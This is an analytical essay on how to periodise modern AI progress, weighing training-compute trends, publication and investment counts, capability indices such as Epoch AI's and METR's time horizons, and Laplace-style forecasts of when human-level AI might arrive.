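Researchers also learned to do more with the same compute. They measure this by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same performance in different years. By 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Progress was faster in some other areas. OpenAI found that the transformer, using 61 times less compute, surpassed a translation system from three years earlier.

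For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for very little of that gain in small models. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a gain of less than tenfold.

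The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute used in 2017. Their largest transformer had only 29 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation, and the direction of the result is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. They attribute most of the gain they could explain to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale.

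If they are right, ideas and computing power are hard to separate. A researcher who had a transformer in the early 1990s would have gained little from it on the computers of the time. That might be partly why so few people took an interest in Schmidhuber's 1991 system, if it was as similar to a transformer as he believes.

However, efficiency studies do little to establish when the current AI spring began. The 44-fold and 22,000-fold estimates both start in 2012, so they can't show whether algorithms improved more slowly before then.

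### Growth to 2026

Training compute has continued to grow fast. In 2024, Epoch AI analysed three times as much data as before and found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with no convincing change in the growth rate over that period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet.

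The table shows how much each trend would give if it lasted ten years. Several of them didn't.

| What was growing | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of milestone systems before 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 21.3 months | about 50-fold |
| Compute of milestone systems, 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 5.7 months | about 2 million-fold |
| Compute of the large-scale group from late 2015 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 9.9 months | about 4,500-fold |
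| Compute of the largest runs, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | about 42 billion-fold |
| Compute of the largest language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5.2 months | about 10 million-fold |
| Number of weights, 1952–2018 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 39.1 months | about 8-fold |

Epoch AI found that training compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew more slowly after about 2018, at about 4.2-fold a year. The size and date of the slowdown depend on how one treats the AlphaGo systems and on whether the fitted trend can jump as well as change slope. One possible explanation, which Epoch AI isn't confident of, is that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so laboratories could scale them up quickly, and growth slowed once they needed large, specially built clusters. In any case, the compute record gives no reason to end a period in 2020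 or 2021.

Higher spending explains much of the difference between the eras. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2-fold annual growth, almost exactly the growth in compute. If budgets had stayed flat in recent years, training compute would have grown about 1.49-fold a year, close to the pre-2010 rate of about 1.48-fold. The match is partly luck, since chip prices move in spurts and the figures cover different years, but Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. This spending buys time on chips as well as the chips themselves, and Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018.

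The steeper slope after the breakpoint partly reflects a growing belief that larger networks would work better, since laboratories would not have increased their spending fivefold every couple of years on methods they expected to fail. That belief came from earlier results, so growth in compute was both a cause and an effect of progress in the 2010s.

### How far to trust the dates

The early data are sparse. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their pre-2010 trend to 19 systems spread over 58 years, or about one every three years, so a change in 2007 would look much the same as one in 2011. The growth may also have accelerated gradually, with no breakpoint. Epoch AI raises this possibility after comparing the periods before and after 2010, but its statistical tests covered only the later period.

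The choice of systems is another weakness. People remember old programs that turned out to matter, and citations favour systems that later became popular. Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement to choose systems since 2020, because the usual signs of importance take years to appear. They expect that a larger sample would include more low-compute systems from recent years than from earlier ones, since minor old papers are harder to find. They warn readers against drawing strong conclusions.

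Compute is also an input, and a system can be important without using much of it. According to Epoch AI's list, the original transformer of 2017 used about a thousandth as much compute as Google's translation program of the year before. A chart of compute would not identify it as one of the decade's turning points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, even though the models came out only a month apart.

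## Papers, people, money and the return of the name "AI"

Training compute grew steadily through the AI winters, so it can't show when people became interested in AI again. Counts of conference visitors, papers, patents and dollars are better for this. They mostly reflect reactions to results people had already seen, so they are good evidence of when researchers, investors and the public noticed the revival, but weaker evidence of when it began. Some of these counts also depend on what people called their work, and for about 20 years many researchers avoided the term "AI".

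### Conferences

Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that attendance at AI conferences fell after 1986, reached its low around 1999 and had recovered by the early 2010s. Two general conferences had dominated the field in the 1980s, AAAI's own and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). By the early 2010s attendees were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks, so attendance at the two older conferences alone would not show much of the recovery.

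Machine learning meetings then grew fastest. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), part of a yearly Stanford series of statistics, reports that two of them, NeurIPS and ICML, drew more than eight times as many people in 2019 as in 2012. Eightfold growth in seven years is about 35% a year. NeurIPS, which began in 1987 as a neural network conference, expected 13,500 people in 2019, while IJCAI had 3,015. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports that large AI conferences as a group grew about 21% a year from 2011. It also says their attendance had grown 3.76-fold by 2019, but this matches 21% a year only if the series ends in 2018, the date of the report that supplied the data.

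By 2025 attendance at NeurIPS had roughly doubled again, to 26,380, and IJCAI's had fallen to about 2,370. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 101,000 attendees in 2025 at all the conferences it tracks. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) notes that recent totals are hard to compare with older ones because they include people who joined online. For example, ICML's attendance jumped in 2021, probably because the meeting was virtual.

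The older figures have problems too. The 2019 report counts a conference as large if it drew more than 3,000 people in 2019, a rule that favours conferences that grew. IJCAI met only every other year until 2014, and the report fills each gap with the average of the meetings before and after it. The 1999 low point is therefore approximate, but filling one-year gaps could not produce a slump of more than 20 years.

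### Preprints and papers

Many AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free website, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. Dean reports that its machine learning sections received more than 32 times as many papers in 2018 as in 2009, a doubling about every 22 months. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019) gives a 20-fold increase in AI papers on the site between 2010 and 2019.

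Part of this growth came from a change in publishing habits. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, note that arXiv was becoming more popular across computer science. They found more than 55% of 2017 NeurIPS papers on it. If researchers had posted only 5% of such papers in 2009 (an invented figure), the change in habit alone would have multiplied the number of papers on arXiv by 11, and a 32-fold increase would represent only about three times as much research.

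Broader counts of AI papers grew much more slowly than the count on arXiv. Peer-reviewed AI papers increased by more than 300% from 1998 to 2018, or a little over 7% a year, according to *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report*, a summary on the OECD's AI website. Stanford HAI finds that AI publications in computer science rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or about 9% a year. The two counts may not define AI in the same way, so the difference between 7% and 9% may not be meaningful.

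These broad counts include subjects such as logic and evolutionary computation, so they can hide a rapid change within the field. Klinger and colleagues measured deep learning's share of computer science papers on arXiv, which is less affected by the site's growing popularity than a count of papers would be. They used a program to find groups of words that tended to occur together in about 130,000 abstracts, then picked out the groups about neural networks. Deep learning's share was 3% before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The result was similar when they counted only the most cited papers of each year.

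This is the best evidence here that research changed direction in the early 2010s, but the two percentages can't show that the change happened in 2012. Klinger and colleagues split the data at that year because of AlexNet, and any rising share will be higher after a split than before it. For example, a share that started at 1% in 2008 and rose by two points every year would average 4% before 2012 and 15% from 2012 to 2018. Their yearly curves do show the share rising especially after 2012 in many subjects, but the curves are three-year averages, so they could easily misplace the turn by a year.

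### A technique for every decade

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, studied the words in every abstract in arXiv's AI section up to November 2018 and found a shift to machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Words like "logic", "rule" and "constraint" became less common, and "data", "network" and "performance" more common. Neural networks became popular in the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, followed a few years later.

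The first of these shifts supports the view that machine learning revived well before AlexNet. It also came later than the move to statistical methods in speech and language research, where Church and Liberman recall that nearly all the main conference papers were statistical by about 2000. The lag may be because researchers who still worked on logic and rules were more likely to file their papers under AI.

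Hao also concluded that the era of deep learning might soon end, because each decade seemed to have had its own leading technique: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, expert systems and their relatives in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support-vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different.

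The abstracts give this pattern little support. ArXiv's AI section goes back only to 1993, so it covers at most three of the six periods. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao describes "steady competition" among several methods, which doesn't fit well with one technique dominating each decade. Hao also acknowledges that the site holds only a fraction of each year's research. The AI section probably missed many deep learning papers, since Klinger and colleagues found many of them filed under computer vision or machine learning.

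The forecast has also done badly so far, since neural networks still dominate AI nearly eight years later. Transformers did replace LSTMs in most language work, but both are neural networks, and if a change of design counts as a new era, the 2010s had several. The rule of one technique per decade depends on how finely the historian divides the techniques.

Domingos gives better evidence of how little people expected the boom. He told Hao that if someone had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be on the front pages, researchers would have thought that person was "smoking something really strong".

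### Patents and investment

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI patents granted worldwide rose about 29% a year, from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024. China received 74% of the 2024 patents, up from less than 20% about a decade earlier. All other countries together received about 33,000, still nearly nine times the world total for 2010. Patent rules differ between countries, and patents vary greatly in influence. The United States received only 12% of the 2024 patents, but American patents account for more than half of the later citations to AI patents granted since 2010. Patent offices take years to examine applications, so a rise in grants reflects decisions companies made earlier.

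Investment has risen even faster, though much less smoothly. The table gives Stanford HAI's worldwide totals, which combine private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI, billions of dollars | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
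| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment was already growing by about a third a year when the series began, so the figures can't show when the growth started. Within the table, 2017, 2020 or 2025 could be read as the year the pace changed. The figures fit Haigh's account, in which companies set up machine learning groups after the successes of neural networks in the early 2010s and large technology firms were soon spending billions. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, less than two years after AlexNet.

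Investment alone is not a reliable way to date AI springs and winters. It fell 44% in the two years after 2021, which by itself would suggest that a winter was starting, but ChatGPT came out in the middle of that decline and public interest in AI soared. Investment didn't pass its 2021 level again until 2025.

A few very large deals can also dominate the totals. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, more than all the corporate investment recorded for 2016. Mergers count towards the totals even when they mostly transfer existing companies to new owners. The totals exclude what companies spend on their own research, as well as investment by Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

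Spending on a technology also does not show that it works. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on Watson, and Amazon lost tens of billions on devices for its voice assistant, Alexa.

### When researchers avoided the name

In the 1990s and 2000s, people who worked on neural networks usually described their subject as machine learning, and later as deep learning or big data. The AI winter had given the term "artificial intelligence" a bad reputation, as Mitchell found when applying for jobs. Companies avoided the term too. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that rule-based programs like the expert systems of the 1980s survived in business software under the name "business logic".

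Stigma wasn't the only reason researchers didn't call their work AI. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had been a largely separate research community since the 1950s, often based in engineering schools. Many of these researchers had never used the name. Neural network specialists also felt out of place at AAAI, where researchers who worked with symbols and rules dominated. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its program committee, but few were interested.

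A count of the words "artificial intelligence" therefore misses much of the work that led to the current spring. When the same researchers later adopt the name, the count rises even if they do no more research than before.

In Google's counts of phrases in books, mentions of "machine learning" rose steeply in the 2010s and overtook both "artificial intelligence" and "computer science", according to Haigh's last column on AI history in Communications of the ACM. Wooldridge wrote in a book published in 2021 that many machine learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to have their work called AI. Haigh thinks this may have been true when Wooldridge wrote it but was already false when the book came out.

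Haigh finds the return of the old name odd, because the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas exciting. He thinks it returned because people know artificial intelligence from films and novels, while "machine learning" sounds technical. The name also made predictions of superhuman machines seem more plausible. He suggests that people warned that large language models will kill everyone would ask how, but that they can easily imagine AI doing so because most of them have seen a *Terminator* film.

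This is plausible, though hard to test, and Haigh probably dates the revival of the name a little late by placing it in the 2020s. The second half of the 2010s is a better date, at least outside the laboratories. Stanford's AI Index originated in 2016, the year Scientific American published "Springtime for AI". In 2019 Hao told general readers that almost everything they heard about AI was due to deep learning. According to the caption of Haigh's own chart, mentions of both terms spiked over the previous eight years, or from about 2017.

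Modern counts try to avoid the problem by sorting papers by subject, whatever their authors called them. Stanford HAI uses a program that recognises 15,000 computer science topics, and counts pattern recognition and computer vision as AI. By this definition, AI made up 40.9% of computer science publications in 2024. This method is fairer to researchers who avoided the name "AI", but it also applies today's broad idea of AI to papers from 2013, many of which would have been called something else at the time.

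### Results, papers, money, public

The table compares the dates at which the various counts turn upwards.

| What people counted | When it turned upwards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning terms in AI abstracts | Late 1990s to early 2000s | Hao |
| Visitors to AI conferences | After about 1999, with full recovery in the early 2010s | Haigh |
| Neural networks in AI abstracts | Early 2010s | Hao |
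| Deep learning's share of computer science preprints | About 2012 | Klinger and colleagues |
| "Machine learning" in books | 2010s | Haigh |
| Corporate investment in AI | By 2014 at the latest, and faster from 2017 | Stanford HAI |
| "Artificial intelligence" as a popular name | Second half of the 2010s | Haigh's chart, Scientific American and Hao |
| Public use of generative AI | After November 2022 | Stanford HAI |

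The first two rows support the view that a recovery began more than ten years before AlexNet. Machine learning was becoming more common in AI abstracts, and conference attendance was rising from its low. For deep learning, the order was roughly results, papers, money and then public use. Neural networks set records in speech from 2009 and won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Their share of papers rose around the same time, investment grew faster from 2017, and use by the general public followed after 2022.

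These delays make sense, because researchers can try a new method within months of reading about it, but writing and publishing a paper takes longer, and training new researchers takes years. Most investors want to see a possible product, and the public needs a finished one that they can use without training. The gap between papers and money is the least certain, because the investment series starts too late to show it and some companies acted almost at once. Money came in response to research results, but it also soon helped produce new ones by paying for much of the later research.

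When the public thinks the AI spring began depends partly on how the technology was packaged. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Yet Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that OpenAI's executives had called ChatGPT a "low key research preview" before its launch. It was a simple way to chat with a language model that the company already had.

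## How the 2010s compare with the years since 2020

Calling the 2010s a golden decade implies that they differed from the years after them as well as the years before. The better case for treating them as a separate period is that researchers built, published and tested AI differently then. The speed of progress is a weaker case, because there is no sign that progress slowed around 2020, and most available measures show faster progress from about 2024.

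### Epoch AI's four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in the pace of AI progress since 2023, using four measures. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. The others are an index of mathematics tests, an index based on the programming test WeirdML V2, and the "time horizon" of the nonprofit METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can handle.

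The mathematics index puts tests of different difficulty on one scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher and a is 1. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, as they do on the Capabilities Index.

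Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of separate lines for "reasoning" models and all others. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest rose towards infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This penalises a flexible curve that matches the past closely but predicts badly.

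Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines predicted best overall. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. It also can't isolate the cause of the speedup, because laboratories began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

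WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their training on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these subjects automatically, so a laboratory can let a model try a problem many times and reward the correct attempts. Business plans and history essays are much harder to check this way, and progress on such tasks may have sped up less, or not at all.

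### When did the slope change?

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best Capabilities Index score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the older one, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet put image recognition three to six years ahead of its earlier pace. The two scales are very different, but the 2024 jump looks modest next to AlexNet's, and the faster progress since then matters more.

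In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the single date that best divides the index into a slower and a faster period. The best fit was 8 April 2024, when the index's growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model was released.

The method probably explains why the breakpoint is early. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the breakpoint, which rules out a jump, so the line has to start rising early to reach the higher scores. The two separate lines in the September 2026 analysis cross in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

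It's also possible that the pace before 2024 was unusually slow. In the data for the earlier analysis, the best score rose about 22 points between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or roughly 17 points a year. Over the next eleven months it rose by less than one point. The apparent acceleration may therefore have been partly a return to the earlier pace after a pause. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, because few benchmarks cover those models.

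### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and gives the same tasks to models.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster at tasks they can do. A two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

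The growth rate depends on the start date. METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Those rates equal increases of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, estimate that AI models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error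 in those estimates could more than double or halve the horizons.

Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are getting better at this kind of work too. METR rated models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" on test design and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

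AI agents do much worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on its own laboratory, estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He adds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

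At lower success rates, the growth looks much closer to METR's. In March, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, they completed 46% and 35%. In both months, doubling the task length lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, so a gain of 23 points corresponds to roughly two doublings in seven months. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, but it suggests that Naam is right about the level and less clearly right about the trend.

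### Mathematics in late 2026

Famous open problems are a useful check because nobody designed them as tests for AI and mathematicians had tried to solve them for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checkable version, as described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before.

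In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying large square tables of numbers, a basic operation in computing. The school method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The proof shows that it is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method behind the result, and that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

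In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. It did so by constructing a counterexample, an "exotic" sphere that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that a proof in Lean confirms the main result.

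None of the best-known AI successes of the 2010s was a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, and AI progress in mathematics clearly did not peak in that decade. Checkable answers help AI most in mathematics, so progress there can't show that AI improved equally fast in other fields.

### Why no single scale covers both decades

No single index of capability can cover both AlexNet and GPT-5. Such an index needs a chain of shared tests, in which weaker and stronger models answer at least some of the same questions. AlexNet could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so it has no scores on mathematics or programming tests.

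The modern indices therefore start late. Epoch AI's standard index excludes models from before 2023. Epoch AI relaxed its rules for the breakpoint analysis but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, and it began that series in December 2021. METR's chart goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, but METR did not retest the pre-2023 models on its newer tasks, partly because testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools.

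The older tests have the opposite problem, because they left later systems little room to improve. ResNet was already beating the best trained annotator on ImageNet in 2015. Much of the remaining error comes from confusing labels and odd photographs, so getting those images right is weak evidence of progress in AI.

Even with a complete series, which decade was faster would still depend on the scale, as the size of AlexNet's lead does. On Epoch AI's scale, 14 points a year is more than twice 6, but another scale could rank every model in the same order and give a different ratio.

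Training compute can be compared across both decades because it is measured in the same unit throughout, and its growth shows no slowdown around 2020. The successes also became broader, though breadth is harder to measure. In the 2010s, deep learning reached one field after another, usually with a new system for each. Now a single model can be tested in many subjects, which allows Epoch AI to compare models by a single score.

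The time it takes to exhaust a test is another rough guide. The protein contest CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold 2 reached 87 points out of 100. Programs beat the best trained annotator on ImageNet five years after the first contest. METR published its time horizons in March 2025, and by January 2026 it had doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

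These three tests differ greatly in difficulty, and people who write tests today may choose questions that models can nearly answer. Models could also do some of METR's tasks at the start, which left them less room to improve. The comparison is weak evidence that progress is faster now, but it isn't what one would expect if AI had slowed down after 2020.

### A different way of doing research

One can defend the idea of a golden decade without the claim about speed. On this view, the 2010s were distinct because people did AI research differently, in at least four ways.

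AI systems of the 2010s mostly did one job each. DeepMind had to train a new network for each Atari game, and neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold could do the other's task. Since GPT-3, people have increasingly used one model for many tasks by describing what they want.

University groups could also compete at the frontier of AI in the 2010s. The Toronto team trained AlexNet on only two gaming graphics cards, while few universities today could pay to train a model like Grok 4. Academics ran the most important contests too. Anyone could enter ImageNet, and the organisers ranked every entry on the same hidden photographs. Companies and specialist institutes now do much of the testing, often on models that outsiders can't examine.

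Researchers also published more of what they did in the 2010s. The AlexNet paper describes the network in enough detail for others to rebuild it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's recent decision to publish one measure of its training, perplexity, took "some consideration" because it helps competitors. The blogger thezvi quotes his post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

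These differences are real, but the changes did not all come at the end of the decade. ResNet, AlphaGo, the transformer and BERT all came from companies, so universities had lost much of their lead by about 2015. Single-purpose systems began to give way between 2018 and 2020. Openness has declined unevenly, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still release the weights of strong models. The period therefore lasts about five years if it is defined by the universities' lead, and closer to ten if it is defined by single-purpose systems.

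### One long period

The years from about 2010 to the present can be seen as a single period because the basic methods have carried over. Throughout, the leading systems have been neural networks trained by back-propagation on chips that do many calculations at once, and compute has grown quickly. Much of what seems new since 2020 also comes from the 2010s, including the transformer and pre-training on unlabelled text. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had already used for Atari games and Go.

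On this view, 2024 marks a change of pace within an existing period, just as 2012 may mark one within a longer recovery. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) object to the usual account of a long preamble followed by a revolution from about 2012. They ask whether the recent acceleration reflects a different kind of progress or larger budgets, and they doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question.

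OpenAI's perplexity figures measure how well its models predict text after their first, longest stage of training. As thezvi points out, the figures barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from later training and the move to reasoning models, which looks more like a new method than a bigger budget for the old one. But perplexity has improved again since GPT-5.3, so the old method still produces gains. The figures are also based on a small amount of test text, and thezvi notes a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact.

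### Candidates for a new period

People who prefer to divide the years since 2010 have several dates to choose from.

| Date | What changed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Language models grew much faster, and pretraining on text became standard | Growth in training compute did not speed up |
| 2020 | GPT-3 did many tasks from a description | Specialised models still beat it on some tests |
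| 2022 | ChatGPT brought AI to the general public | OpenAI already had the underlying model |
| 2024 | Reasoning models appeared, and scores rose faster | Most of the evidence is from mathematics and programming |
| 2025 | AI began to speed up AI research noticeably | The evidence comes mainly from one company |

Of the first four dates, only 2024 coincides with a measured change in how fast general capability improved, partly because the index starts in December 2021 and can't show a breakpoint in 2018 or 2020. GPT-3 may have changed that rate as much as o1 did, but nobody has the data to find out. 2018 and 2020 are better understood as changes in what a model is for, and 2022 as the date when the public noticed.

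The evidence for 2025 comes from the eleven weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, though it is very unsure of that number. It also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which is consistent with the pause after GPT-4.

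The change is much harder to see from outside the AI companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means AI repeatedly improving itself, thezvi concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI's public index shows no second acceleration so far. In mid-August 2026 the best score was 162.5, two points below the linear trend extrapolated from the first reasoning models.

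## How the chosen start date changes forecasts

People use the history of AI to forecast how soon machines will match humans, how long the current spring will last and whether a winter will follow. The start date a forecaster chooses can change the forecast greatly or hardly at all, depending on what else goes into the calculation.

### Counting failed attempts

Suppose someone knew only that people had tried to build human-level AI every year since 1956 and had always failed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in the next year from this record. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

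Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) first uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020. Human-level AI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than paying the human. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 gives 64 years without success and 16 more to come, for which the rule gives a 20% chance.

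Davidson doesn't try a 2012 start date. Under the same rule, it would leave only eight years without AGI to count as failures and raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to 64%.

The start date seems to matter so much here mostly because Laplace's rule is flawed. The rule takes no account of how hard the task is, so it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Applied from 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and applied from 2012, an 89% chance by 2020. Neither forecast came true, so the rule is a poor guide to 2036.

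Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The regime start-time is the date from which the forecaster begins to count failed attempts.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.
- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, 50 failures reduce the chance for the next trial to 1/150 with one virtual success, but to 1/600 with a tenth of one.

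With a first-trial probability of 1/N and v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is:

1/(N + n/v)

Davidson prefers one virtual success. To get the chance of at least one success in the next k trials, one multiplies together the chances of failing each time and subtracts the result from 1. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. It gives a probability of 16/(2 + 64 + 15) = 16/81, or about 20%, for a 1956 start and 16/(2 + 8 + 15) = 16/25, or 64%, for a 2012 start. With Davidson's central value of 300 for N, the probabilities are 16/379, or 4.2%, and 16/323, or 5.0%.

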